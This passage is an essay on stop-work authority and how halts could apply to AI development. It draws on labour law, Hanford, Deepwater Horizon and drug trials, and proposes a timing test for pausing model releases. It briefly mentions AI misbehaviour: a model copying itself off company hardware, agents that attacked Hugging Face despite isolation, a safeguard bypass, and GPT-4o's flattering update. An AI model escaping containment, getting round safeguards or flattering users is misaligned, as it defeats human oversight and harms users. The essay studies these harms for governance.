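French workers can withdraw from a grave and imminent danger to themselves. Since 2013, they have also had a right and duty to alert their employer when they believe in good faith that the firm's products or manufacturing processes pose a serious risk to public health or the environment. The risk need not be imminent and can be to people outside the firm, but the alert doesn't halt the work. When an elected staff representative raises the alert, the employer has to examine the situation with that person. If the two disagree, or a month passes without a response, the representative can go to the prefect, who represents the state locally. That timetable might suit a slow leak into a river, but it would be useless for stopping a release of model weights due within days.

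| Rule | What must be near | Who must be in danger | What staff may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, individual worker | The exposure | That worker | Stop their own work |
| Australia, trained representative | The exposure | Workers in the represented group | Direct them to stop |
| Canada since 2014 | The threat, unless it is serious | The worker or, in some cases, another employee | Refuse the work |
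| ILO Convention 155 | The danger, which must also be serious | That worker | Leave, with protection from undue consequences |
| France, public health alert | Nothing | The public or the environment | Alert the employer |

An AI developer worried about harm to outsiders would want the scope shown in the last row combined with a power to stop work. California's refinery rule comes closer to this than anything in the table because it covers hazards that are not imminent. However, only the qualified operator can order the shutdown.

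### The uranium workers at TNS

One American case tested whether people may stop work over a danger that takes years to show. TNS, a company in Jonesboro, Tennessee, made armour-piercing ammunition from depleted uranium, whose dust is mildly radioactive and can cause cancer and kidney damage. On 1 May 1981 the union's members walked out, saying they would return when the company had corrected the safety problems that inspectors kept finding. TNS hired permanent replacements that summer and refused to take the workers back when they offered to return the following February. US employers may generally do this to strikers, but under federal labour law, people who quit work in good faith over "abnormally dangerous conditions" are not on strike.

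The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that decides such disputes, dismissed the complaint in 1992, but its members did not agree on why. Two of the four would have protected the walkout only if the workers reasonably believed, on objective evidence, either that conditions had become much worse and now threatened imminent danger, or that past exposure had built up until any more would bring an unacceptable risk of future injury. An appeals court sent the case back in 1995 and told the Board to produce a rule that a majority supported.

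In the NLRB's *TNS, Inc. and Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers International Union, AFL–CIO* (1999), the majority rejected the earlier test because it placed too heavy a burden on workers. Under the new test, the workers must have believed in good faith that conditions were abnormally dangerous, that belief must have contributed to the walkout, objective evidence must support the belief, and the danger must have posed an immediate threat.

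The Board then gave "immediate" an unusual meaning. It reasoned that with a cumulative poison there will probably never be one moment when leaving is obviously necessary, so it required only "a presently existing, reasonable possibility of serious incipient or future illness or injury". Workers who waited for something more definite might learn only when the disease appeared that they had stayed far too long.

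The company appealed, and in *TNS, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2002) the Sixth Circuit accepted the four-part test, remarking that the fourth part was so loosely defined that it was not hard to satisfy. The court relied on a doctrine of deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so the test might not survive a new challenge.

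The workers lost anyway. Uranium dust had exceeded the permitted concentration at 11 workstations, and 19.5 per cent of employees had given at least one urine sample above the "action" level in the standard the state used. But the judges found that TNS had largely complied with regulatory limits, which included a considerable safety margin. The regulators could have closed the plant but had not, and the judges held that this had to count against the workers' belief. They also thought it unfair to charge the company for the Board's delays, which by then had stretched the case over two decades.

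At TNS, the official limits on uranium were a bigger obstacle than immediacy. This should worry anyone who wants to copy the rule for AI, because those limits came from outside the company, whereas an AI developer often sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. If the developer's decisions carried the same weight as the official limits, management could defeat an objection by citing its own finding that nothing was wrong. The judges left room for exceptions where the regulator had missed egregious evidence, was poorly informed, or was "moving too slowly for the circumstances". The last exception, like the American definition, depends on how fast the danger develops compared with how fast people deal with it.

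### Counting to the point of no return

The NLRB rejected a test that would have required workers to identify a threshold in their own bodies, whereas the threshold for some decisions about AI is a date.

The point of no return is the last moment when someone can still prevent a harm. In a trench it comes seconds before the walls collapse, so a rule based only on when the harm will occur works well enough. With asbestos it may come thirty years before the harm, and the Australian wording is based on the earlier point. An AI developer could generalise this by measuring only the time left until the point of no return, and halting work if ordinary review would take longer.

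Let *N* be the number of days until the point of no return and *R* the number of days that reviewers need to reach a decision and carry it out. If there are credible grounds to suspect serious harm, a halt is due when

*N* < *R*.

The number of days until the harm itself does not appear.

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights in 3 days. A late test result suggests that the model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and the safety team needs 14 days to repeat the test and decide what to do. Nobody can recall published weights, so the review would finish 11 days too late to prevent the release. A halt is due because the time left before publication (*N*, 3 days) is shorter than the time the review needs (*R*, 14 days). This is true even though misuse, if it ever happens, is perhaps a year away. Someone who compared the review time with that year would wrongly see no urgency.

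The halt would be modest. It would delay publication by 11 days if the review ran to schedule, and staff could keep using the model internally and training other models unless there were a separate reason to worry about that. The developer could have avoided the halt by starting the review two weeks before the publication date. A company that repeatedly had to stop this way would have a good reason to test earlier.

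The date of the harm can still matter indirectly, because people may be able to use the time before it to prevent it. If a published model is good at finding software flaws, defenders might repair most of the important ones before attackers learn to use it well. They could then still prevent the harm after publication, even though publication is irreversible. A year is less likely to be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine against a pathogen nobody has seen yet. The developer has to ask what could stop the harm after publication, and how confident it is that someone would do so.

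Both *N* and *R* are estimates. If the developer underestimates the review time, the weights may be public before the reviewers finish, whereas an overestimate causes a delay of a few days. A cautious developer would therefore use the longest plausible review time and the earliest plausible point of no return.

Ordinary staff can also apply this part of the test more easily than most of what a halt requires. An engineer who cannot interpret a pathogen evaluation can still check the release date and ask the safety team how long it needs. This only helps if the company lets the engineer see both the release date and the safety team's estimate, and somebody still has to establish that the suspicion is credible.

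### A model that the developer can still withdraw

Suppose the developer runs the model only on its own computers, and the worry is that people who rely on it for financial advice are gradually taking more risk than they realise. The developer can withdraw the model today, next week or in two months. A 14-day review will finish well before the developer loses that option, so *N* is larger than *R* and the case for an emergency halt is weak, even if the total harm could become large.

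Anthropic showed in June 2026 that a developer can quickly withdraw a hosted model after release and later restore it. On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released to the public, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from that model and from a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The withdrawal was disruptive, and Anthropic objected to it. The company restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a filter to block the method that had got round the model's safeguards.

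The appropriate tool for a slow harm from a hosted model is a scheduled review, on a date the company cannot quietly drop, attended by someone with the power to withdraw the model. Reviews have to be frequent enough to keep the harm between them tolerable, because withdrawing a model doesn't restore the savings people have already lost. Waiting can also make withdrawal harder. A hospital that has rebuilt its appointments system around a model will resist losing it more in the second year than in the first month.

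Some harms are irreversible even when a model is hosted. A thief may copy the weights, an agent may delete the only copy of a customer's records, or a user may receive instructions for a weapon and keep them. Each becomes irreversible at its own point and needs its own comparison. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the distinction this test needs, separating reversible from irreversible threats when it assesses catastrophic harm from the company's internal use of its models.

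### Acting on a forecast

A change in the pace of research, unlike a publication, has no specific date. If AI systems help to build their successors, new models may arrive faster, leaving people less time to test each one even though testing takes as long as before. This may go on for months before anybody measures it.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for accelerating AI progress. The company meets it if AI capabilities advance as far in one year as they would have in two at the baseline pace, automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to produce still more acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company need only "observe or expect" such a doubling for the policy to apply. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based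 on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", rather than on observations of its current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

The company had a practical reason for using a forecast. It acknowledges in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". A benchmark can show that progress has sped up only after researchers have built the faster-improving models. In October, Anthropic had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Under the test, waiting for measurements adds their delay to *R*. A developer that insists on observed results may therefore always be late, and a forecast lets it start earlier.

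The record from the summer shows that the measurements would have settled little. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

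A forecast is even harder for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, and Zinner points out that the November filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. An employee who wanted to use that forecast to call or dispute a halt would have nothing definite to cite. If a forecast gave a figure and a date, people could at least check later whether it was right.

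Meeting the threshold did not commit Anthropic to stopping. Its policy describes plans to record critical AI development work, pursue ambitious security research and assess its models' alignment more systematically. Then, on 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer chooses, or is required, to hold it back at signs of trouble. Pausing a model's general release does not by itself slow its use in research, where the acceleration happens.

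### If everything is a last chance

Anyone who wants to stop a project can describe its next step as the last chance to prevent a disaster. They can say that this training run might produce a model that escapes, or that this research paper might give a reckless competitor the idea it lacks. If the right to stop work covers distant harms, nobody can refute such a claim by waiting a week. The right could also attract people with other motives. TNS argued that its workers were after money, since they walked out the day after their contract expired, during negotiations over a new one. The NLRB answered that a genuine fear of danger still counted even if the workers also wanted a better contract, but it required objective evidence for the fear.

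In May 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on drilling new wells in water deeper than 500 feet, which halted work on 33 exploratory wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supplied the rigs, sued. On 22 June, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium. He found no adequate explanation in the department's report of why the failure of one rig made every other deepwater rig an imminent danger, or why the limit was set at 500 feet. Several engineers whom the department had consulted had also publicly objected that they never endorsed a blanket moratorium.

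An appeals court declined to suspend the ruling, and on 12 July the department replaced the moratorium with one based on types of drilling equipment instead of water depth, though it covered largely the same rigs. The department explained its reasons much more fully this time. One was that the ships and crews needed to fight a second spill were still busy with the first. It lifted the new moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early. Feldman later held the department in contempt for its conduct after the ruling, but the appeals court overturned that decision in 2012 because the original order had not forbidden a new moratorium.

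Hornbeck therefore only partly supports the objection. Feldman did block a halt that was much broader than the reasons given for it, and an AI developer that suspended every model because one had misbehaved would invite the same criticism. But the department eventually got most of its pause by explaining why it needed one. The shortage of spill-response ships was also a better reason than a general fear of deep water, because the shortage would make a second accident worse and people could see whether it had eased.

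Comparing *N* with *R* requires reasons of this more specific kind. Whoever calls the halt has to name the step that nobody can undo, say when it will happen, and say which review would not finish before then. Colleagues can check each of these claims. The following cases are invented.

| Concern | Next step that nobody can undo | Days until that step | Days that review needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
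| Model may help to make a pathogen | Publishing the weights | 3 | 14 | Halt publication |
| Agent may corrupt a customer's only backup | Giving it permission to edit the backup | 1 | 5 | Withhold the permission |
| Hosted model may encourage risky investing | None expected during the review | More than 30 | 30 | Continue and review on schedule |
| "This line of research is dangerous" | None named | Unknown | 14 | No halt on this ground yet |

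Even a step that meets the timing condition may not be worth stopping. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information is on the way, waiting has a value of its own. That value is finite, and a rough calculation shows what it depends on. Let *p* be the probability that publication would cause the harm, *q* the probability that the review would catch and prevent it, *H* the size of the harm and *C* the cost of the delay. The delay is worth its cost when

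*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*.

If an 11-day delay costs $10 million, the chance of harm is 1 per cent and the review would catch half of such cases, the harm has to exceed $2 billion for the delay to be worthwhile. An epidemic could easily cause that much harm, but slightly more convincing spam probably would not. Nobody will know these numbers precisely, and a determined person could inflate the estimate of harm until any halt looked worthwhile, but they would have to put it in writing, where others could challenge it.

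The fourth row of the table is the hard one, because a danger may have a point of no return that nobody can date, and people who warn of it vaguely may be right. Hastings-Woodhouse's fear that a model could copy itself off the company's hardware during training is an example, since this might happen at any hour and leave no sign. A strict reading of the test would never allow a halt in that case, while a generous one would allow a halt on any day of the run.

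A developer can deal with part of this problem by setting deadlines where none exist. It could require a completed review before a run passes a set amount of computing, or before an agent first gets access to the internet. A run that reached its checkpoint before the review was finished would have to wait. Like the shutdown limit in a chemical plant, each checkpoint would have to come well before the danger, but an AI developer would have to place it partly by guesswork.

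## A stop-work order over invisible vapours at Hanford

A rule based on deadlines is hard to apply to a danger whose timing nobody can predict. Workers at the Hanford nuclear site faced such a danger for decades. Invisible toxic vapours could escape from underground waste tanks at any hour, and instruments rarely detected them. In July 2016 a council of unions stopped all work around the tanks unless everyone there used supplied air (clean air from a bottle or hose). This was a conditional halt, which stops work only where a stated precaution is missing. Because the precaution applied all the time, the unions didn't have to predict the next release.

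### Why the readings settled nothing

Hanford stores about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 tanks, arranged in 18 fenced groups called tank farms. Flammable gas would build up in a sealed tank, so the tanks vent to the open air through filters that catch radioactive particles but let chemical vapours pass. NIOSH's *Review of Hanford Tank Farm Worker Safety and Health Programs* (2016) reports more than 1,800 chemicals in the waste, about 1,500 of which are also in the space above it. The mixture changes when crews pump or stir the waste, and some chemicals may break down before a laboratory can identify them.

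On 3 July 1987, three workers reported symptoms near a fan that drew air out of one tank. One missed 7 weeks of work and another missed 13.5. A test shortly afterwards found no significant hazard. But samples from the same area four and six days later contained more than 60 parts per million of ammonia, along with unidentified organic vapours, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Follow-up Assessment of Progress on Actions Taken to Address Tank Vapor Concerns* (2017). None of these samples could show what the workers had breathed.

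The same problem persisted for decades. In 2004, *Health Hazard Evaluation Report 2004-0145-2941*, by Boudreau and Cardarelli, found that staff had often not monitored the air during an exposure, and that analysing gas from the tanks could take weeks or months. By 2016 the contractor running the tank farms, Washington River Protection Solutions (WRPS), had collected thousands of air samples, and few if any exceeded the exposure limits. NIOSH warned that a clean sample did not prove that nobody had been exposed, because technicians usually arrived after a delay and their instruments could not detect every chemical.

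Averaging could also hide a release, because many exposure limits apply to the average over an eight-hour shift. If a worker breathes a chemical at 100 times its limit for one minute and clean air for the other 479, the average is about a fifth of the limit and the shift looks safe. NIOSH found signs that, after a reported release in April 2016, WRPS had converted short readings into eight-hour averages. Many of the chemicals had no short-term limit to use instead.

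In 2014, after more than two dozen workers had sought medical checks within a few weeks, WRPS commissioned an independent team led by another government laboratory. The Synergist, a magazine for workplace health specialists, reported that the averaged readings did not match the workers' symptoms. The team still concluded that the combination of testimony and data "strongly suggests a causal link" between the vapours and ill health, particularly irritation of the nose and throat. Average exposures could therefore have met the limits, as WRPS said, while short bursts made people ill.

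The vapours were invisible, but people smelled something odd and felt ill on the spot. The team described the exposures as "dramatic and essentially instantaneous events", according to *Chemical Vapor Reports and Legal Filings*, a page by Hanford Challenge, which campaigns for the workers. People could not tell what they had breathed, where it had come from or whether it would damage their health years later.

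### The order of 11 July 2016

In spring 2016, crews were emptying a leaking tank, AY-102. They had planned to work at night and at weekends, when fewer people were nearby, but switched to around-the-clock work after finding a larger leak. In late April, workers inside and outside the tank farms reported odours and symptoms. By late June, 53 workers had gone for medical checks, The Columbian reported. Doctors cleared nearly all of them to return to work.

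On 20 June the Hanford Atomic Metal Trades Council, which represents 15 unions, sent WRPS a list of demands, including supplied air for everyone inside any tank farm. WRPS had required supplied air at the older, single-walled tanks since late 2014, so the dispute was mainly about the 28 newer, double-walled ones. WRPS refused, arguing that no data supported using it for routine work there and that the 2014 team had not recommended it.

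The council's president, Dave Molnaa, then issued a "standing stop work order" on 11 July. It would last until everyone working inside the fence of any tank farm was required to wear supplied air, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Union Group Calls Halt to Hanford Tank Work Without Respirators* (2016). The council first pulled workers out of a farm of double-walled tanks, then later that day out of a farm of single-walled tanks where some people were working without supplied air. WRPS obeyed the order but disputed the need for it. *Some Hanford workers stop in vapor dispute* (Geranios, 2016) reported that WRPS's president called stopping work a responsibility as well as a right.

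One worker could also stop work at Hanford. ExchangeMonitor's *Stop Work Order Resolved at Hanford Tank Farm* describes a separate case in which a single union employee raised a concern about beryllium, a toxic metal, and work stopped from one afternoon to the next. A stop by one worker may be enough when people can resolve the concern within a day. But the vapour dispute had gone on for almost thirty years, and a lone worker could hardly have kept the tank farms closed for weeks while negotiating with the contractor and finding experts. The council could do this because its unions represented 909 of the contractor's 2,094 employees.

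The order allowed work to continue if workers used supplied air. But when NIOSH's team toured the site two weeks later, nobody was working inside the fences, and the team attributed this to the order. A conditional halt can temporarily become a full one, perhaps because the employer is not ready to meet the condition.

### A test for lifting the halt

On 31 August, after federal mediation, WRPS and the council agreed on terms for ending the halt. Everyone inside the tank farms would wear supplied air until tests showed that a lighter cartridge respirator, which filters the surrounding air, gave enough protection. An independent reviewer chosen by the council would have to agree with the results.

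Engineers drew vapour from inside the tanks and from their exhaust systems, passed it through cartridges for 16 hours and measured 59 chemicals on both sides. A cartridge failed if a chemical coming out stayed above a tenth of its exposure limit, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which analysed the results. The review team reported in a slide presentation, *Howard’ Adventure at the Department of Energy’s Hanford, WA Reservation*, that ammonia was the first chemical to get through in almost every test. The union and management limited each cartridge to three hours of continuous use.

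In these tests, engineers had to find out only whether a filter could cope with vapour taken straight from the source. They could answer that without knowing what had made people ill in April or when the next release would come, which nobody had managed to work out.

However, the tests covered only 59 of some 1,500 chemicals, and traces of furans, which can cause cancer, passed through the cartridges. The reviewers joined only after the contractor had designed and finished the tests, so they could judge the results but not choose what to measure.

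The first relaxation took effect on 14 March 2017, at one farm of double-walled tanks and only for tasks that neither disturbed the waste nor reached into a tank. Anyone who still wanted supplied air could normally have it. Further changes came farm by farm. The experts had expected the review to take three months, but it lasted more than three years.

### The halt in court

Washington State, Hanford Challenge and a local plumbers' union had sued the Department of Energy and WRPS over the vapours in 2015. Ten days after the stop-work order, they asked a federal judge to impose protections before the trial. The department and WRPS offered interim measures in return for more time to respond, and the judge ordered those measures on 3 August. They included supplied air inside every tank farm and a halt to all work that disturbed the waste, unless safety required it.

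The full stop also prolonged another hazard by delaying the emptying of AY-102, the leaking tank. Crews had hoped to resume that work as early as September but restarted in December, as ExchangeMonitor's *Waste Retrieval Resumes at Hanford Tank AY-102* (2016) reported. The unions' conditional halt would have let the work continue with supplied air.

On 15 November the judge refused to order further protections. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motions for Preliminary Injunction and Defendants’ Motions to Strike* accepts that the vapours had made employees seriously ill. But the judge found the harm was no longer imminent, because everyone now had to wear supplied air and the plaintiffs conceded there had been no exposures since. The judge also gave weight to the harm that leaking tanks could do if the clean-up fell behind.

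That reasoning makes sense for a judge deciding whether to add protections, but it would be a bad way to decide when to lift a halt. If a halt prevented injuries, the lack of injuries would count as a reason to end it. The August agreement avoided this problem by requiring WRPS to show that something else would protect people before it dropped supplied air, even if months had passed without an injury.

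The parties settled in September 2018 without admitting anything. Under the *Settlement Agreement* (2018), the Department of Energy and WRPS promised to install more ventilation and to test equipment that destroys vapours. The agreement with the unions remained separate, but if WRPS ended that agreement early or substantially changed it, the plaintiffs could try to revive the lawsuit. This gave management a reason to keep following the lifting test after the original dispute had subsided.

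### What the precaution cost

Supplied air seems to have protected workers. By March 2017 none had reported a possible exposure while wearing it, according to *Hanford officials, unions agree on limited change to vapor protection* (Cary, 2017). But the equipment weighed about 35 pounds and made tasks take 50 per cent longer. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Follow-up Assessment of Progress on Actions Taken to Address Tank Vapor Concerns* (2018) found that first-aid injuries had increased, and workers blamed the equipment for muscle and joint injuries. The department's assessors objected that the rule was "not risk-based", because it applied almost regardless of the task. NIOSH thought respirators of any kind should be used only until the site could control the vapours at their source.

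The halt did not restore trust either. NIOSH found that many workers doubted that management believed they were being made ill, while some managers doubted that the unions were acting in good faith. In the department's focus groups in August 2016, 76 per cent of participants agreed that they would not face retaliation for raising concerns about vapours. Fifteen months later, 86 per cent agreed that they would not face retaliation from managers, and 85 per cent agreed that they would not face it from co-workers, though neither set of groups was a representative sample. Construction workers also had a financial reason to keep quiet, because they could be sent home without pay if they reported an odour and the site had to be evacuated.

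Hanford later relied heavily on ammonia as a warning sign. Workers carried personal monitors that sounded an alarm when ammonia reached 6 parts per million. Every tank contains ammonia, but its level does not reliably predict the levels of other vapours. In June 2021, nine workers wearing filtered respirators smelled something while digging at a farm of single-walled tanks, and three of them spent 24 hours in hospital. WRPS concluded that the likely cause was exhaust from a motorised wheelbarrow. It had found no contamination in 65 soil samples, and no monitor had shown ammonia at the alarm level.

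Hanford Challenge asked why, if exhaust was the cause, the monitoring had not detected it. It also objected that WRPS had not reported the incident as a vapour exposure (Cary, 2021, *Hanford investigation says toxic waste vapors didn’t sicken workers. Some question that*). Since late 2020, Hanford had counted an incident as a reportable vapour event only if monitors detected enough ammonia. Union representatives had helped to agree this rule, but it meant a release with little ammonia might never appear in the record.

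### What an AI developer could copy

Hanford shows that people can use stop-work authority against a danger they cannot see or put a date on. For an AI developer, the most useful feature of the order is that it set a condition for work to continue. Staff who feared that a model might attack outside systems could demand that it run only on isolated computers, while letting the rest of the work continue. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra had this form, but management set the condition, while the Hanford workers imposed theirs on an employer that disagreed.

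A condition is only as effective as the precaution it requires. Supplied air protects the wearer even from gases that nobody has identified, and anyone can see whether a colleague is wearing it. Isolation is the nearest equivalent for an AI model, but it is harder to check, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were supposed to be isolated.

A collective order could also help AI staff. A staff body could demand test results that a lone engineer might never see, appoint its own expert and maintain a halt through a long dispute. It could settle in advance what evidence would be enough to lift the halt and who would judge it, although tests for a model would be harder to design than tests for a cartridge. The developer would first have to recognise such a body, whereas Hanford's council already had a contract with the employer and the power to withdraw hundreds of workers.

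AI developers would find it harder to replace the workers' symptoms. The air samples at Hanford looked reassuring for years, but people kept doubting them because their colleagues kept falling ill. If an evaluation wrongly shows that a model is safe, nobody at the developer will fall ill. The first people to notice may be outsiders who don't know which model harmed them or whom to tell.

The workers who stopped the job at Hanford breathed the vapours and carried the 35-pound equipment themselves, so they had strong reasons both to demand protection and to accept lighter equipment once it was safe. At an AI developer, the staff would bear some of the burden of a halt, but the outsiders in danger would have no say in starting or lifting it.

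## Harm that builds up from many small events

Hanford's workers couldn't say what they had breathed, but they could name the days when colleagues fell ill. Some harms from AI can't be tied to particular days. Suppose a chatbot is slightly too willing to agree with people. It tells one user that an angry email sounds justified and another that giving up a medicine is an understandable choice. A reviewer would probably let any one of these replies pass. But across hundreds of millions of conversations, the same tendency could put many people in hospital.

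Stop-work authority is a poor fit for harm that builds up from many small events because it applies to a particular task that someone judges too dangerous to do now. When only the total is harmful, no single step justifies a stop-work order, and stopping one step would prevent almost none of the harm. Someone has to track the total, and the developer has to decide what total is bad enough to justify stopping work.

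### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of reply users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A reviewer approving the changes one at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them.

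Before the launch, the standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before its release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. The company had been discussing the risk of flattery for a while, but its launch process didn't test for it.

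OpenAI therefore had to choose between favorable measurements and a few testers' unease. It released the update because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem, since people often enjoy flattery. User approval had also become part of the training, so the trial partly measured whether the model had learned to win approval.

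Staff monitored the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could act this fast partly because the change was abrupt and it had an earlier version to go back to. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year. If it had spread the same shift across all five, each version would have seemed much like the one before, and staff might have struggled to say which one to restore.

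OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could also block a launch. Until then, the tests that could block one had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company promised to act on testers' impressions or indirect measurements even when user trials looked good, and it began adding tests for flattery. These changes give testers' unease more weight but don't let a tester hold a launch. Even under the new rules, someone who felt in 2025 that the model was slightly off would have had to persuade whoever made the decision.

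### How often anyone stops a harmful system

OpenAI's withdrawal of the update was unusual, since nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the incidents that Perez studied. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit organisation. Perez used 80 of the 1,480 incidents recorded up to May 2026 to develop a set of questions about whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. Claude and Codex, which come from rival companies, then independently answered the questions for the other 1,400. Perez settled their disagreements using rules fixed beforehand, and dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

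A later apology, software fix or lawsuit did not count as a stop, nor did a withdrawal after the harm was complete. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a means of stopping the system but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either the technology or the legal or institutional power to use it was missing.

| Type of harm | Incidents where the power was missing | Incidents where the technology was missing |
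|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

Perez illustrates the missing power with COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts used its scores for years in bail and sentencing decisions. Critics documented that the scores were inaccurate and racially skewed, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending the software, and the courts that heard challenges did not halt it. Each score affects one defendant, and a racial skew shows up only when somebody compares thousands of scores.

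Chatbots and similar systems account for 18 of the 51 physical cases with missing technology. Most of these involved self-harm or harm from medical advice. The developer could already have withdrawn the whole chatbot in these cases, so the missing technology was presumably a reliable way to recognise the danger and step in during the conversation.

The results depend on how well the two models classified the incidents. They agreed in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Adjusted for chance, their agreement on feasibility was 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they agreed and changed the answer in 5.

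The division between missing powers and missing technology is even less certain, because Perez has no agreement figure for it. Under the rules, harms from deepfakes and similar content also counted as legal gaps, although no reliable screening for such content exists. Someone who gave more weight to the lack of screening would move many of these incidents to missing technology.

The 80 per cent figure comes from a catalogue of things that went wrong, so it probably omits many systems that people stopped early. A small change in how a chatbot talks to everyone may also never produce an incident for anyone to report.

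### Counting people in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 per cent showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some people fall into more than one group.

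These shares are small, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning. By December 2026, OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users. If the shares have stayed the same, the figures are now 840,000 and 1.8 million. The true numbers may be lower, because people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out.

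The shares are also uncertain because the signs are so rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand, false positives alone would produce a share of about 0.1 per cent, more than the 0.07 per cent that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases, and that its estimates may change considerably as its methods improve.

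Even a perfect count of people in distress would not show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed. Some people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. The chatbot may harm them, help them or make no difference. To find out, someone would have to compare them with similar people who used a different model or no chatbot.

A developer can more easily count how often its model responds badly to people in distress. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced such responses by 65 to 80 per cent, depending on the type of distress. The developer has more direct control over these responses, but counting them doesn't measure injuries. The count also depends on the definition of a bad response, and the clinicians who helped OpenAI judge the replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

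### How a medical trial stops on a count

Doctors face the same difficulty with drugs. Torcetrapib was a Pfizer drug for raising HDL, or "good", cholesterol. In a trial of 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease, about half took torcetrapib with the established drug atorvastatin, and the rest took atorvastatin alone. After a year, good cholesterol had risen by 72.1 per cent and bad cholesterol had fallen by 24.9 per cent among those taking torcetrapib (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007, *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*).

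The drug was also killing some patients, but no doctor treating them could have known, because they already had heart disease or diabetes and a heart attack was no surprise. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* puts the increase in mortality at 0.4 percentage points over a median of 550 days, or about one extra death for every 250 patients. None of the 148 patients at one London centre died.

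The difference was visible to the data monitoring board, an independent group that can see the results for each half of a trial while the company running it cannot. In early November 2006, the board told Pfizer that there was no reason to stop, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). By 2 December, it had counted 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among the others (93 and 59 in the final count). Earlier that week, a Pfizer executive had told investors that the company was preparing to apply for approval, Patient Care Online reported.

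Pfizer accepted the advice to stop, ended all its other torcetrapib trials and asked doctors to tell patients to stop taking the drug immediately. Nobody knew why the drug was dangerous, and Barter and colleagues still could not explain it a year later, but the board needed only the two death counts to recommend stopping. Without the 51 deaths for comparison, 82 deaths among several thousand ill people might have looked normal.

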